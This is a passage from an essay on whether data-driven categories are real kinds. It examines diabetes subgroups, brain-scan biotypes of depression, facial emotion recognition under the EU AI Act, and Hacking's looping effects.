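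According to Mori and colleagues, Aoki and colleagues tested whether something similar could explain the diabetes groups. They simulated patients with realistically correlated measurements but no separate groups, and k-means still produced all four Swedish types. This shows that k-means could have produced the original groups without any natural boundaries. It doesn't prove that those groups are artificial, because the correlations came from a trial of people with long-standing diabetes and heart or artery disease.

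Patients are often close to a boundary between groups. Mori and colleagues describe two women with identical measurements except for BMI, which is 30.0 in one and 30.5 in the other. The standard method puts the first in the mild age-related group and the second in the mild obesity-related group. In a German study, almost one patient in four changed group within five years of diagnosis. Treatment can also cause a change, since a patient who loses a lot of weight on a drug may no longer fit her original group.

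### Groups against simple measurements

Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, asked whether the groups help doctors. They found much the same five groups in a drug trial with 4,351 participants and compared how well these and ordinary measurements predicted patients' outcomes. Age at diagnosis alone explained 9 per cent of the variation in how patients' blood sugar changed over time, and the groups explained 8 per cent. A standard measure of kidney function at the start of the trial predicted chronic kidney disease better than the groups did.

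The groups differed in how well they responded to three types of drug, but a formula that used sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and blood sugar was better at choosing a drug for each patient. Dennis and colleagues built both methods from the first trial and tested them on a second. Long-term blood sugar fell further in patients who received the drug a method recommended than in those who received a different one. The difference was 3.9 millimoles per mole for the formula and 1.8 for the groups.

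This comparison puts the groups at a slight disadvantage, because sorting patients into a few classes discards information. A class will rarely predict any single outcome better than the measurements that define it. A vet could likewise predict how much a wolf will eat better from its weight than from its species. But if the diabetes groups marked sharp natural divisions, knowing a patient's group should give a doctor information that a simple formula misses, and in these trials it apparently didn't.

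The trials excluded people with poor kidney function, which probably made the severe groups look milder than they are. Mori and colleagues know of only one trial designed in advance to compare how the groups respond to treatment. It compared two newer types of drug in 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients. One drug lowered blood sugar more than the other, and the difference was about the same in both groups. Its patients also had fairly mild cases, and it lasted only six months, so it could not show whether the drugs prevent kidney disease more in one group than in the other.

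Ahlqvist and colleagues have defended their groups as "a more holistic view of type 2 diabetes" than a separate formula for each outcome. One label can give a doctor a rough idea of many risks. There is also some evidence that the groups have different causes. Patients in the insulin-resistant group have more liver fat than those in the other groups, and theirs is the only group not associated with genes that impair insulin release. Such evidence could persuade a realist that the severe groups reflect different mechanisms, even if there are no sharp boundaries between groups, but the case for the two mild groups is much weaker.

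The groups do not yet meet the standard of fit with practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Subtypes of newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and risk of complications*, note that doctors don't use them because clinics don't routinely measure fasting insulin and glucose. The researchers instead looked for subtypes in the electronic records of 727,076 American patients. Lund University, where Ahlqvist works, reports that her colleagues have followed Swedish patients for up to 14 years and are examining how different groups fare on different drugs, which might lead to controlled trials.

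### Brain scans and types of depression

Psychiatrists diagnose depression from symptoms. The American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine, including low mood or loss of interest. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a 2024 review, counts 227 combinations that qualify. Two patients can have the same diagnosis and share only one symptom, so researchers have good reason to suspect that the diagnosis covers several conditions.

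In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four types of depression based on brain scans. Their study used scans of more than 1,100 patients and healthy volunteers, according to *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, but they formed the types from 220 patients with treatment-resistant depression. The team scanned each patient's brain at rest and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. They then kept the connections that correlated best with patients' symptoms. *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains that they did this to stop differences in age, sex or brain size from dominating the groups.

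Next they used canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. They clustered the patients by their scores on the first two weighted sums of connections. The four types differed in their symptoms and in how well they responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain. When the team assigned 92 more patients to the types from their scans alone, the symptoms of each type were similar to those in the first group.

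Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They also found very high correlations between connections and symptoms, 0.99 and 0.97. But when they calculated the weights from nine-tenths of the patients and tested them on the remaining tenth, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

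Chance can explain the high figures. With 187 patients, an unrelated connection and symptom will typically show a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative. But the team had 37,675 connections and 17 symptoms, or 640,475 pairs, and chance alone should produce about 150 pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.27. The procedure kept the 150 most promising connections, and with 150 weights to adjust for only 187 patients, it could fit the symptoms almost perfectly. Dinga and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the symptoms among the patients. In about 64 per cent of shuffles, the first correlation was at least as high as in the real data.

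The clusters were no more reliable. Three groups fitted the Dutch data best, but simulated patients drawn from a single smooth distribution clustered just as well in 45 per cent of simulations by one score and 19 per cent by another. Leaving out a single patient noticeably changed the groups. Drysdale and colleagues had also checked stability, but only after choosing the connections and weights, which were the unstable part of the method.

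Dinga and colleagues did not show that the four types are unreal. Their patients were less ill than those in the original study, and about 30 per cent were not depressed when scanned. They also used a different questionnaire and did not test the prediction about magnetic stimulation. The original study's 92 additional patients remain indirect evidence of some link between scans and symptoms. But that study did not test the claim a realist most needs, that its patients formed separate groups at all.

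Researchers have kept looking for types of depression. The 2024 review lists studies that found two, three or four types, sometimes with opposing results about how the types relate to symptoms, and it found no biological test that could identify depression or predict how a patient would respond to treatment. In the same year, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* used a few measurements chosen on theoretical grounds instead of thousands. Patients with one of its types responded better than the others to a behavioural treatment, those with another responded worse to it, and those with a third did better on the antidepressant venlafaxine. The paper advises caution about these results because it is the first study of its type. In August 2026, *Association of Depressive Symptom Scores with Multimodal Brain Imaging and Behavioral Phenotypes*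 still described findings about brain connections in depression as highly inconsistent.

Doctors, patients and insurers all use the ordinary diagnosis, so human practice supports it. Neither standard yet supports a set of types based on brain scans. But the ordinary diagnosis influences the search for better ones. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* points out that researchers who choose patients by the manual's categories bias their results towards those categories. If one brain condition causes depression in some people and anxiety in others, a team that scans only depressed people will see only some of its effects.

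### Reading emotions from faces

Commercial systems for recognising emotion usually sort faces into a few classes, often the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Developers generally train these systems on photographs that people have labelled, and the labels may not match what the person in the photograph felt.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who held differing views of emotion, published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than a thousand papers. They asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, and whether people make that face only when they feel it. They found that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than expected by chance, but that neither link is strong enough for someone to read a feeling from a face. According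 to Barrett's summary of the evidence, people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry.

Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees are angry and 30 of them scowl. Suppose also that 90 of the 900 who aren't angry scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. A camera system that reports every scowl as anger will label 120 people as angry when only 30 of them are, and it will miss the other 70 angry employees.

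Two studies Barrett worked on support the review. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderately reliable and specific facial movements. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read faces as the theory of universal expressions predicts.

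Researchers who believe in basic emotions have evidence too. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* mentions a study in which people in 27 countries largely agreed about which of Ekman's six emotions each face showed. But this agreement is about what people see in a face, and may not extend to what the person feels. In the traditional explanation of why faces vary, as *When You're Smiling* describes it, each emotion has a typical facial pattern, and people depart from it because of social rules about what to show, efforts to hide their feelings, or local custom. This is reasonable if researchers can measure the rules and the hiding separately. If they assume that any angry person who doesn't scowl is hiding her anger, no observation could count against the theory.

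The better reply is to give up the six classes. In an article in the same issue as Barrett's review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that six is far too few and that people express emotions with the voice and body as well as the face. Cowen, Keltner and others later analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to short films, and compared their facial expressions with the feelings they reported. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different feelings. Faces therefore carry more information about feelings than Barrett's criticism of the six classes might suggest, but a system that reports one of six emotions makes poor use of it. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) observe in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that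 scientists are still debating the subject 150 years after Darwin wrote about it.

If the standard is how people classify faces, a system that calls a scowl "angry" does well, since many people would say the same. But Goodman's own rule excludes the generalization "Everyone who scowls is angry" because it has plenty of counterexamples, however often people have made that inference. A realist can believe that anger is a real state with its own causes and still deny that a scowl is a good way to detect it.

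Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the science, including the variation between cultures, situations and individuals, as well as the imbalance of power between employers and staff and how intrusive the systems are. Better categories would address only the scientific doubts, and they might make the other concerns worse by letting employers read emotions more accurately.

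### When people change to fit a category

Employees who know that a camera scores their smiles will probably smile more. Hacking studied this sort of effect in psychiatry and used the term "interactive kinds" for kinds of people whose members change in response to being classified. Patients, their families and their therapists can learn of a diagnosis and respond to it, whereas classifying a sample as gold doesn't change the sample.

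His best-known example is multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. The diagnosis attracted a lot of publicity, more unhappy people began to show the symptoms, and therapists encouraged further personalities to come forward. Hacking reports that within about a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. Doctors then changed their description of the disorder to match the new patients, which in turn affected later patients. He called this a looping effect.

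A patient with diabetes who changes group after losing weight on a drug differs from Hacking's example, in which much of the change comes from people's ideas about the category. The diagnosis may have led to the prescription, but the drug would work on someone who had never heard of the groups.

It is hard to see how anyone could check a category like multiple personality against a fixed world. If a researcher in 1970 predicted that patients would have two or three personalities, and a colleague in the 1980s found 17, the first researcher might still have been right about the patients of 1970. Replication normally assumes that new cases belong to the same kind as the old ones, but here the earlier research may have changed the later patients. A program trained on the first patients would fail on the later ones for the same reason.

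Realists reply that a kind can be real even if it changes or depends on people. Khalidi points out that people have classified dogs for thousands of years and bred them to suit the classes. Dogs changed greatly as a result, but zoologists can still study them. Another philosopher, Ron Mallon, argues that social mechanisms can maintain a human kind much as interbreeding maintains the cluster of properties that wolves share. When everyone knows about a category and expects others to act on it, laws, habits and incentives can keep its members alike for a long time. Judges, for example, share training, duties and ways of speaking because institutions select them and penalise those who depart too far from the role.

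This reply gives researchers a mechanism to test. If therapists' expectations produced the extra personalities, patients whose therapists never ask about them should have fewer. If, as many of the therapists believed, the personalities arise from childhood trauma regardless of what therapists expect, the number should not depend much on whether their therapists ask about them.

With this reply, however, the realist has to concede that if people's use of a category helps keep its members alike, then practice helps make the category right, as Goodman said. Practice does this by changing people, and not merely by giving a word a longer history. A realist can accept this for judges and patients and still deny it for jadeite.

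Developers would need to retest a system that classifies people after it came into use. They could compare people who know how the system scores them with similar people who don't. For example, if a system scores cheerfulness from smiles on camera, and scores rise only among people who know this while their reported mood stays the same, then smiles have become a worse sign of happiness because people know they are being scored on them.
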